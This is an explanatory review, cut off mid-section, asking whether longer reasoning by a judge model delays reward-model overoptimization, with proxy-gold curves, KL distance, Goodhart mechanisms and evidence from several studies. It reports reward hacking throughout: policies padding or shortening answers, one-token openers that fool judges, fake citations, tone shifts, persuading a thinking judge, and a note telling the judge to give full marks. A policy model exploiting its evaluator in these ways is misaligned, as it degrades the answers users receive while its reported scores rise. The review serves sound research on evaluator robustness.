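# Does more evaluator thinking delay reward-model overoptimization?

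## What is reward-model overoptimization, and what does it mean for an evaluator to think?

In reward-model overoptimization, a language model trained to score well with an automatic grader writes better answers for a while and then worse ones, although its score keeps rising. The grader is usually a second language model that stands in for human raters and copies their preferences imperfectly. Many graders now write out some reasoning before they give a score, and a developer can pay for them to reason longer. Whether longer reasoning delays the decline in answer quality is an open question.

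### Why a model does the grading

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but not whether an explanation of a symptom is clear and no longer than it needs to be. For tasks like this, developers ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns many such choices into a training signal.

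People are too expensive to supply that signal directly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a language model's judgment. Training also requires many judgments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, so a single run could require grading more than a million answers.

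So developers replace the rater with a model. An *evaluator* is any model that scores answers. The language model that produces the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

There are two common ways to optimize a policy against an evaluator. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high scorers more probable. This repeats with new answers for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. As Lambert points out, this doesn't change the policy's weights, but it still selects for answers the evaluator scores highly, and the selection gets stronger as n grows.

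### When the score and the answers part ways

Evaluators sometimes favour features of a response other than its quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists exploiting writing style, especially response length, as the most common way for a policy to gain reward without giving better answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) traced most of the reward gained in three training set-ups to longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the full method's improvement.

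Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, with an evaluator that checked each answer against a list of criteria. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of criteria met, weighted by importance, rose from 29% to 43%. Three stronger models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the list. Completeness rose by about a point, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

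The *proxy reward* is the evaluator score being optimized. The *gold reward* comes from a reference standard that stands in for true quality and is not used for optimization. In the medical example, the criteria supply the proxy reward and the three stronger models supply the gold reward. The gold reward is imperfect here because those models also make mistakes.

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Another of the medical runs, with a weaker evaluator, shows this. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the policy at intervals on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, the *peak*. Overoptimization followed, with the score falling to 0.277 by step 450 while the reward from the training evaluator kept rising almost to the end.

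This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy has improved at what the evaluator measures, on new prompts as well as old ones. But the evaluator was measuring slightly the wrong thing.

Penalizing long answers can lead the policy to exploit a different flaw in the evaluator. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that subtracted a fixed amount from the evaluator's score for every hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty caused the changes in confidence and accuracy, since both stayed at their starting levels in runs without it. This is a good reason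 to look for a better evaluator instead of adding more corrections for individual flaws.

Describing these curves also takes some measure of how hard the developer has pushed. Training steps will do within a single run. For comparisons, researchers often use *KL distance*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ]

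Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the trained policy π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. A distance of zero means the two policies behave identically. At one nat, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before training. Many training runs subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward, which keeps the policy close to π₀.

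Best-of-n also has a KL distance, even though it changes no weights, because the highest-scoring of n samples is not a typical draw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which was the first paper to carefully measure the rise and fall of gold reward, uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for this distance. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats and a thousand give about 5.9, so the number of samples needed rises quickly with distance.

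### Three evaluators and one boiled egg

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The policy gives a correct time, six minutes, in the middle of four paragraphs. One of the paragraphs claims that brown eggs need twice as long as white ones.

A *scalar reward model* takes in the question and the answer and returns a number, say 2.3. It is a language model with a "value head", a component that outputs a number instead of words. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the standard training method. The developer supplies pairs of answers with the human choice marked, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A reader can't tell from the 2.3 whether the brown eggs counted against the answer.

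An *answer-only judge* is a language model that still outputs text, so the developer can give it marking instructions in plain words, along with the question and the answer. It writes its verdict, such as "7", immediately. Some papers call it a non-reasoning judge.

A *thinking judge* receives the same material but writes out its reasoning before giving a mark. It might note that six minutes is correct, that shell colour doesn't affect cooking time and that most of the text is padding, and then give a "4". Or it might praise the answer for its thoroughness and give an "8". Reasoning gives the judge a chance to catch the error but doesn't guarantee that it will.

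*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) formally distinguishes answer-only judges from thinking judges when the task is to compare two answers. An answer-only judge v samples its verdict I from v(I | x, y_A, y_B), where y_A and y_B are the two answers to prompt x. A thinking judge first samples a reasoning trace z, then samples the verdict from v(I | x, y_A, y_B, z). In this literature, "thinking" means only that the judge produces text before the verdict and that the verdict depends on that text.

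A widely used judge prompt that Lambert reprints includes a mild form of this. The judge must compare the two answers and give a short explanation before its verdict, without letting the length of the answers influence the result. A developer can give instructions like these to a judge but not to a scalar reward model, though the judge may not follow them.

The *thinking budget* is the number of tokens a judge may use for reasoning per verdict. Liu and colleagues built three versions of one judge whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, ranging from roughly a couple of sentences to a page or two.

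### From a verdict to a reward

A scalar reward model's output can go straight into training. A judge's verdict is text, and it needs converting.

Whole-number marks are a coarse reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one Liu and colleagues used, compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt and reinforce those above the group's average. If all eight answers in a group get a 7, the algorithm learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore used the *expected score* as the reward. Before a judge writes its mark, it assigns a probability to every mark from 0 to 9, and the expected score is the sum of each mark times its probability. A judge that puts 10% on a 6, 60% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.2. Two answers that would both be marked 7 can then get different rewards, with the higher reward going to the one that was closer to an 8.

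With a thinking judge, those probabilities depend on a trace that the judge has just sampled. A second run on the same egg answer may produce a different trace, which may change the reward.

Judges that compare answers need a different way to turn verdicts into rewards. The reward can be a *win rate*, the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats. An answer that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Marking eight answers individually takes eight verdicts, while comparing every pair takes twenty-eight, and Liu and colleagues report that training with pairwise verdicts took about six times as long on the same hardware. *RRC* (2026) describes a variant that ranks answers against a set of anchor responses.

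Training can also work without a numerical reward. Raychev and colleagues had the policy write two answers to each prompt and had the judge compare them in both orders, because judges tend to favour the first answer. If the two verdicts cancelled out, they discarded the pair. Otherwise they trained the policy on the preference using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

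### Ways to spend more on an evaluator

Longer reasoning is one of several ways to use extra computing power. A developer could instead use a larger judge, or sample several independent verdicts and average them or take a majority vote.

These methods have different effects. Averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias, so if a judge overrates padding every time, the average of sixteen verdicts will overrate it too. A larger model may contain more information about eggs. Longer reasoning doesn't add information to the judge, but it gives the judge more room to apply the information it has to the answer.

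Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared all of these on RewardBench, a fixed collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They tested small judges from one model family with thinking on and off. For the judge with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Combining several answer-only verdicts took three times as much computation as a single verdict and added less than a point. Moving from the answer-only judge with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion added about 11 points. Raychev and colleagues also saw only modest gains from majority votes over 5 and 16 verdicts from thinking judges.

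Jayarao and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly. They had another model pad the worse answer in each pair and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. The judge's consistency was 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it.

All of these figures measure *static agreement*, which is how well an evaluator matches the gold standard on a fixed set of answers. They look promising for delaying overoptimization, but nobody had optimized those answers against the evaluator. A policy in training writes new answers at every step and drifts towards whatever the evaluator overrates. An evaluator that resists padding nine times in ten on a benchmark may still have another weakness that grading a million answers will expose.

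The question is therefore whether gold reward starts to fall later in optimization when the judge has a larger thinking budget and nothing else changes. The comparison has to hold constant the judge's underlying model, the labels it learned from and the number of verdicts per answer, as well as the policy, the optimization method and the gold standard.

A comparison should hold the judge's size constant because Liu and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges delay the decline without any reasoning. It should also distinguish the *position* of the peak from its *height*. A bigger thinking budget might raise gold reward at every step of the medical run above and still leave the downturn at step 200. In that case, the extra thinking would improve the policy without delaying overoptimization.

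## How is the proxy-gold curve measured, and what would count as a delay?

Drawing a proxy-gold curve requires gold scores for a large number of answers at every stage of optimization, and human ratings cost too much for that. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it using examples it had labelled, much as an ordinary reward model learns from examples labelled by people.

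The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

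With this design, the researcher can collect as many gold scores as the experiment needs. The main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the experiment can't detect damage where the gold model itself departs from what people want.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it returned a sentence about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

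### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance. Near the starting policy, KL behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β controls how sharply the curve bends down. β also controls the bending in the reinforcement learning formula, but that formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

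The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit, so neither follows from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The peak is where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

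For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd*.

Squaring d* gives the KL distance at the peak. (One caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the peak's position.)

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to β. With α at 1, cutting β by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from a KL distance of 7.4 to 20.1. The same proportional cut multiplies the KL distance of a best-of-n peak by only about 1.6.

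### What moved the curve

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every proxy size, so the later peaks for larger proxies came entirely from the smaller β. Under best-of-n, α also changed with proxy size.

More training data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher score.

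In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, although one might expect a stronger policy to do so. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

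Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but didn't measurably change the gold score there. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty didn't prevent the decline in gold score under answer-only judges.

### A later peak can have several causes

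Suppose a best-of-n experiment with some evaluator gives α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL distance of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach. The table compares this invented evaluator with four variations.

| Invented evaluator | α | β | KL at peak | n at peak | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| Weaker bending | 1.0 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 180,000 | 1.67 |
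| Steeper start | 1.2 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 22,000 | 1.80 |
| Both coefficients up by a fifth | 1.2 | 0.24 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.50 |
| Stretched | 0.8 | 0.128 | 9.8 | 47,000 | 1.25 |

Lowering β to 0.15 means the evaluator's mistakes do less harm as selection gets stronger, and the peak moves out to 11.1 nats. Most people who hope a better evaluator will delay overoptimization have this change in mind.

Raising α to 1.2 also delays the peak, to 9 nats, and lifts it higher than the change in β did, but the curve bends exactly as strongly as before. The evaluator is better at telling ordinary answers apart, and the extra gain takes longer to wear off. So a later peak alone doesn't show that an evaluator resists exploitation better. A researcher has to fit the whole curve to know which coefficient changed. This matters because Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of evaluator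 error.

When both coefficients rise by a fifth, the peak is higher but occurs at the same point. Changing the units of the gold reward can have the same effect. Peak positions are therefore easier to compare across studies than peak heights, since one study may use marks out of nine and another the percentage of criteria met.

The stretched evaluator's only advantage is a later peak. Its curve rises and falls through the same gold rewards as the baseline's, with the same maximum, but the policy has to move 1.25 times as far, as measured by d, to reach each one.

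The position of a peak is also hard to measure, because the top of the curve is flat. With the baseline evaluator, the gold reward is 1.20 at 4 nats, 1.25 at the peak and 1.20 again at 9 nats. That range corresponds to about 150 to 22,000 samples, all within 4% of the maximum. A little noise in the gold scores can therefore shift the apparent peak a long way without changing its height much.

Gold ratings in real runs are noisy. Raychev and colleagues rated policies with Elo, a scale computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Between steps 450 and 460, the gold rating fell from 577 to 502 in a run with a thinking judge fine-tuned for judging, and rose from 414 to 542 in a run with an off-the-shelf thinking judge, which reversed the order of the two runs. For their main comparison, the researchers therefore reported the average of each run's five best snapshots alongside the single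 best one.

### A slower fall from the same peak

Recent studies have replaced the 6-billion-parameter gold model with much stronger judges. In the medical experiment described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a gold reward from the same criteria as the proxy. They counted a criterion as met only when models from three companies all agreed that it was.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured the whole curve with judges of this kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 questions outside the training set. GPT-4o mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that costs twenty times as much, gave the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2%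 near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

A gold judge that is too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, because a constant error moves the whole curve up or down without bending it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an error that changes as the policy's answers change could bend it, so they also examined individual criteria. At step 600, the two judges disagreed on 44% of all the criteria they checked. On 41.5%, the proxy judge gave a pass and the gold judge a fail, and on the other 2.5% the reverse happened. A lenient proxy judge would also make one-sided errors, so the stronger evidence is that the share of wrongly passed criteria kept growing during training.

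To fix this, they dropped a random part of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. On the medical questions, the best gold score was 31.2% with all the criteria, 30.9% with about 30% of them dropped and 31.5% with about half dropped. The averages over steps 400 to 600 were further apart, at 28.2%, 29.2% and 30.1%. The effect was larger in a second experiment, on science questions. All three runs peaked near step 200, but by step 600 the run with all the criteria had lost 21.5 points, and the other two had lost 18.0 and 16.4.

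Dropout therefore slowed the decline but left the peak in about the same position. Another method gave extra weight to the criteria on which answers to the same prompt differed most. Its best score, 31.0%, was nearly the same as the ordinary run's, but it declined faster, averaging 27.0% over the later steps. Recording only the peaks would have missed the difference between these methods. Nearly all of these comparisons rest on one run per condition, so gaps of a point or two deserve little weight, though the science result is harder to attribute to chance.

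### What "delay" could mean

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies the definition of overoptimization to each pair of successive measurements. When scores are noisy, a single dip is weak evidence, so a claim of delay has to be based on when a sustained fall begins.

A delay literally means a later peak, which gives a developer more room to optimize before quality drops. A higher peak is a separate benefit, and only a developer who stops at about the right time gets it. Both can happen at once, as they did when Liu and colleagues moved to larger answer-only judges.

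A slower fall in the gold score after its peak helps a developer who trains past that peak. This is a common problem, because a developer who could check the gold score constantly would have less need of a proxy. Raychev and colleagues measured the drop from the peak to the end of training, which averaged 60 Elo points with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking judges.

Gold reward may not fall within the range tested. Liu and colleagues saw no fall by step 1,200 with their thinking judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two of the six best runs in Raychev and colleagues' study had their highest gold rating at the last snapshot, step 460. Results like these put a lower limit on where the peak could be, but they can't rule out a later one. Gold reward can also stay high because the policy has learned to fool the gold judge too, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

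Some curves have no peak to delay. If the proxy always equals the gold reward plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and choosing from more samples never lowers the average gold reward. Wahi cites Khalaf and colleagues, who describe other shapes, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement.

### How high the peak can go

The amount of preference data limits the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL distance the policy may travel, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

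√min(log M, K).

If the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the best of m random answers beats the average by an amount that grows like √(2 log m), so each further gain needs many more answers to choose from. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the gain they allow depends on log M. The distance K imposes a similar limit, because moving K nats is about as selective as picking the best of e^K answers. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

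To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and scalar proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. The evidence for the square root is weaker, since a line in log M explained 99.0%. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet tested the rule on trained policies.

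On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats of optimization. Optimizing further than the data support doesn't raise gold reward, but it doesn't necessarily lower it either. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing against that proxy makes gold reward plateau. Gold reward falls only if the evaluator scores some answers higher than its evidence warrants.

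The rule is also a reason to train thinking and answer-only judges on the same number of labels, since extra labels alone could raise the peak. It doesn't set a ceiling for thinking judges, because it includes only the information about answers that comes from the comparisons, and a pretrained judge also has a great deal in its weights.

### Steps, distance or score

Whether one peak comes later than another can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training steps or KL distance. Suppose that a policy trained with an answer-only judge peaks at step 200 and one trained with a thinking judge peaks at step 300. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If d increases by 0.02 per step under the answer-only judge and by 0.01 under the thinking judge,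 the peaks are at d = 4 and d = 3, or 16 and 9 nats. The thinking judge's peak then comes 100 steps later but at a smaller KL distance.

Developers pay for training steps, so measuring delay in steps is useful for practical decisions. But the step at which gold reward starts to fall depends on both how robust the evaluator is and how fast it moves the policy. A KL penalty, for example, can postpone the fall in gold reward to a later step without changing the gold reward at each KL distance. Judges also differ in how fast they move the policy. Liu and colleagues found that proxy reward climbed more slowly under a judge with a medium thinking budget than under one with a low budget. With their smallest judges, it climbed more slowly under thinking than under answer-only judging. Slower learning could therefore account for some of any delay they measured in steps.

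Measuring optimization by KL distance removes differences in speed, and it gave Gao and colleagues clean curves within a single optimization method. It is misleading for comparisons across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage of the curve. A policy can also drift in ways that increase KL but affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward.

Even within best-of-n, the usual formula gives only an upper bound on the distance, as Wahi notes, citing a result by Beirami and colleagues. The true distance can be much lower when a judge gives whole-number scores. If a tenth of all answers get the top score and ties are broken at random, choosing the best of a thousand samples amounts to drawing at random from that tenth. The true distance is then about 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. A scalar reward model rarely gives two answers the same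 score, so with the same number of samples its distance would be much closer to 5.9.

KL records can also be poor. The KL values that Raychev and colleagues kept from their runs were at least partly smoothed, and some were negative, which a true KL distance cannot be. They published plots against these values but chose not to draw quantitative conclusions from them.

The proxy score is a third possible axis. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. This works when the proxies share a scale, and they had recalibrated theirs to do so. Two judges may not share one. Raychev and colleagues computed separate Elo ratings for each judge, so a proxy rating of 1,500 under one judge doesn't mean the same as 1,500 under another. The gap between proxy and gold scores has the same weakness because it depends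 on the units.

Yang and colleagues tested whether dropping criteria only slows the policy down, without relying on these scales. They compared runs at the point where the proxy judge was wrongly passing the same share of criteria. On the medical questions, at a share of 40%, the gold score was 28.5% in the ordinary run and 31.3% in the run that dropped half the criteria. On the science questions, at a share of 35%, the scores were 50.8% and 52.5%. If dropout had only slowed the policy down along the same path, the scores in each pair would have matched.

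## Why might more thinking move the peak, and why might it not?

More thinking might delay the peak. Gold reward falls because the policy exploits the evaluator's mistakes, and an evaluator that thinks for longer usually makes fewer mistakes. But only some kinds of mistake make gold reward fall, and more thinking may mostly remove the other kinds.

### Four ways a score goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

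*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, so the team is better than average, but not as good as its height suggests.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the fit holds for ordinary cases but not for extreme ones. Among ordinary answers to the egg question, longer ones may well be better, but that stops being true once a policy has stretched its answers to six paragraphs.

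*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure, for example by adding a note that tells the judge to award full marks.

Gao and colleagues matched these mechanisms to the two coefficients of their curves. They linked regressional error to α, the initial slope, and expected extremal error to account for most of β, which bends the curve down. They expected causal error to behave like regressional error. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models. They didn't measure the four kinds of error separately, so this mapping is an interpretation of the curves.

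### What averaging can and can't do

Regressional error has a simple formula. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow bell curves. When the proxy score rises by one unit, the expected gold reward rises by

Var X / (Var X + Var Z).

A high score is partly quality and partly luck, in proportion to their variances.

Averaging several verdicts shrinks the part of a judge's error that changes from run to run, but not the part that stays the same, such as a false belief about brown eggs. Suppose Var X is 1 and each part of the error has a variance of 0.5. With a single verdict, each unit of proxy reward brings 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 units of gold reward. Averaging four verdicts divides the variance of the changing part by four, which raises the gold reward per unit to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.62. Averaging more verdicts cannot raise it above 1/(1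 + 0.5) = 0.67.

Averaged scores are also less spread out, so the benefit at a fixed number of samples is smaller. In best-of-n, the expected gold reward is proportional to Var X divided by the square root of (Var X + Var Z). Averaging four verdicts raises this ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, and averaging more can't raise it above 0.82. If α rises by the same 11% and β stays the same, the baseline evaluator from the earlier table would peak at 7.7 nats instead of 6.25. Unlimited voting would raise the peak to only 8.3 nats.

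Error of this kind can't produce a peak by itself, because the fraction is always positive. Even if the error had 99 times the variance of the gold reward, each extra unit of proxy reward would still add 0.01 units of gold reward. Optimization would be very inefficient, but it wouldn't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that something other than this kind of error was involved.

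*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with distributions other than bell curves. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A judge that marks from 0 to 9 can't make unlimited errors, but it can occasionally give a 9 to a worthless answer, and strong selection will find those answers.

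The potential advantage of thinking over voting is that it can correct mistakes the judge would otherwise repeat. If thinking halves the shared error to 0.25, then by the same arithmetic a single thinking verdict scores 1/1.75 = 0.57, which is worse than averaging four quick ones. But averaging many thinking verdicts can reach 0.80, well above the limit for quick verdicts. If sampling a trace also raises the random error to 0.75, the score for a single thinking verdict falls back to 0.50.

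### Does thinking correct repeated mistakes?

On some benchmarks, thinking improves a judge's accuracy more than voting, which combines several quick verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two on a set of difficult chat answers. Their judge with 4 billion parameters chose the better answer 60.1% of the time without thinking, 61.7% with voting, and 78.8% with thinking. If most of the mistakes had been random, voting should have helped more.

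The thinking judge alone was right on 22.5% of the difficult pairs, the answer-only judge alone was right on 4.0%, and both were wrong on 17.3%. A judge also needs some ability to begin with to benefit much from thinking. With thinking, the smallest judge tested, which has 0.6 billion parameters, went from 44.5% to 46.6% on the same set, and both scores are below chance.

Current models still judge more accurately when they reason first. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs that measures whether a judge can recognize correct answers. Reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 84.4% to 93.1%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 65.6% to 84.0%, about level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 9.7% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning, but at most 2.6% for the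 large judges that reasoned first.

The evidence is less clear outside questions of correctness. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a reference answer and either 10 or 8,192 tokens to decide whether a solution was right. On maths, 8 of 13 judges did better with 10 tokens. On general questions, mostly about common sense, 8 of 13 did better with 8,192 tokens to reason, and one gained 23 points on a single dataset.

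More thinking may not improve a judge's agreement with people about open-ended quality at all. Subramanian compared judges' scores with human ratings of helpfulness. Every judge that generates text had a rank correlation of 0.43 or 0.44, from a cheap model without thinking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, with a version trained to reason. The reasoning version agreed much more closely with large language models about the quality of conversations (0.57 against 0.21), but slightly less closely with people about the quality of summaries (0.48 against 0.52). The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is still a reason for caution when the gold standard is itself a language model.

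If thinking replaces surface cues with checks of content, it should help with causal error, because the judge can check a long answer for information instead of rewarding its length. It could also help with extremal error. As the policy adds padding, a quick judge may keep raising its scores, while a thinking judge may detect that the extra text adds nothing. The judge's error would then grow more slowly as the policy moves away from its starting point, which means a smaller β.

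This has a precedent in scalar reward models, where larger evaluators had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues also proposed that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this. If the same were true of thinking judges, higher benchmark accuracy would lead fairly directly to a later peak.

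### Mistakes that survive thinking

A judge's reasoning traces and verdicts all come from the same weights. If the judge has learned something false, it may just apply it more carefully when it reasons for longer.

Laddha and colleagues give a formula for how much voting can help when judges share mistakes. For K judges that each err with probability ε, the variance of the averaged error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

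where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, four verdicts still leave 62.5% of the variance, as in the example above. As ρ approaches 1, extra verdicts stop helping. Laddha and colleagues then formed every possible jury of three from their five best judges. The best jury reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. These were different models and they still shared most of their mistakes, so repeated verdicts from one model probably overlap even more.

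Some blind spots persist in large thinking judges. Subramanian reports that fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that generates text, including Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Several models that output a probability without writing any text were at least as resistant. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone with the same content, the text-generating judges kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. A policy could easily learn to add fake citations or adjust its tone, and neither would make its answers more accurate.

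The blind spots can be much cruder than that. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop. The judge kept marking these answers as correct, even though it had a reference answer to compare them against. The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a single colon and a blank space, on several judges. On average, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted them 66.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. On school arithmetic, though, o1 accepted one of the openers 37% of the time.

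Zhao and colleagues also let two judges reason and take a majority vote over five verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while that of a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The larger judge's rate fell from 51% to 5% on a dataset of mixed subjects but rose from 88% to 96% on one of school arithmetic. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

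One plausible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself and accepts the empty response because its own solution matches the reference. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger judge's false acceptances on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, which fits this explanation.

More training data fixed the problem far more reliably than reasoning did. The researchers cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them all as wrong and added them to a judge's training set. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time. These are older models, and a current judge may do better on these responses. But the episode shows that reasoning can make a blind spot worse, and that a policy can find one without guidance.

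### Can an answer persuade the judge?

A thinking judge's reasoning trace depends on the answer it is judging, so the policy can raise its score either by influencing the verdict directly or by steering the reasoning that leads to it. For example, a confident but false derivation might have little effect on an answer-only judge, while a thinking judge may follow it line by line and accept its conclusion.

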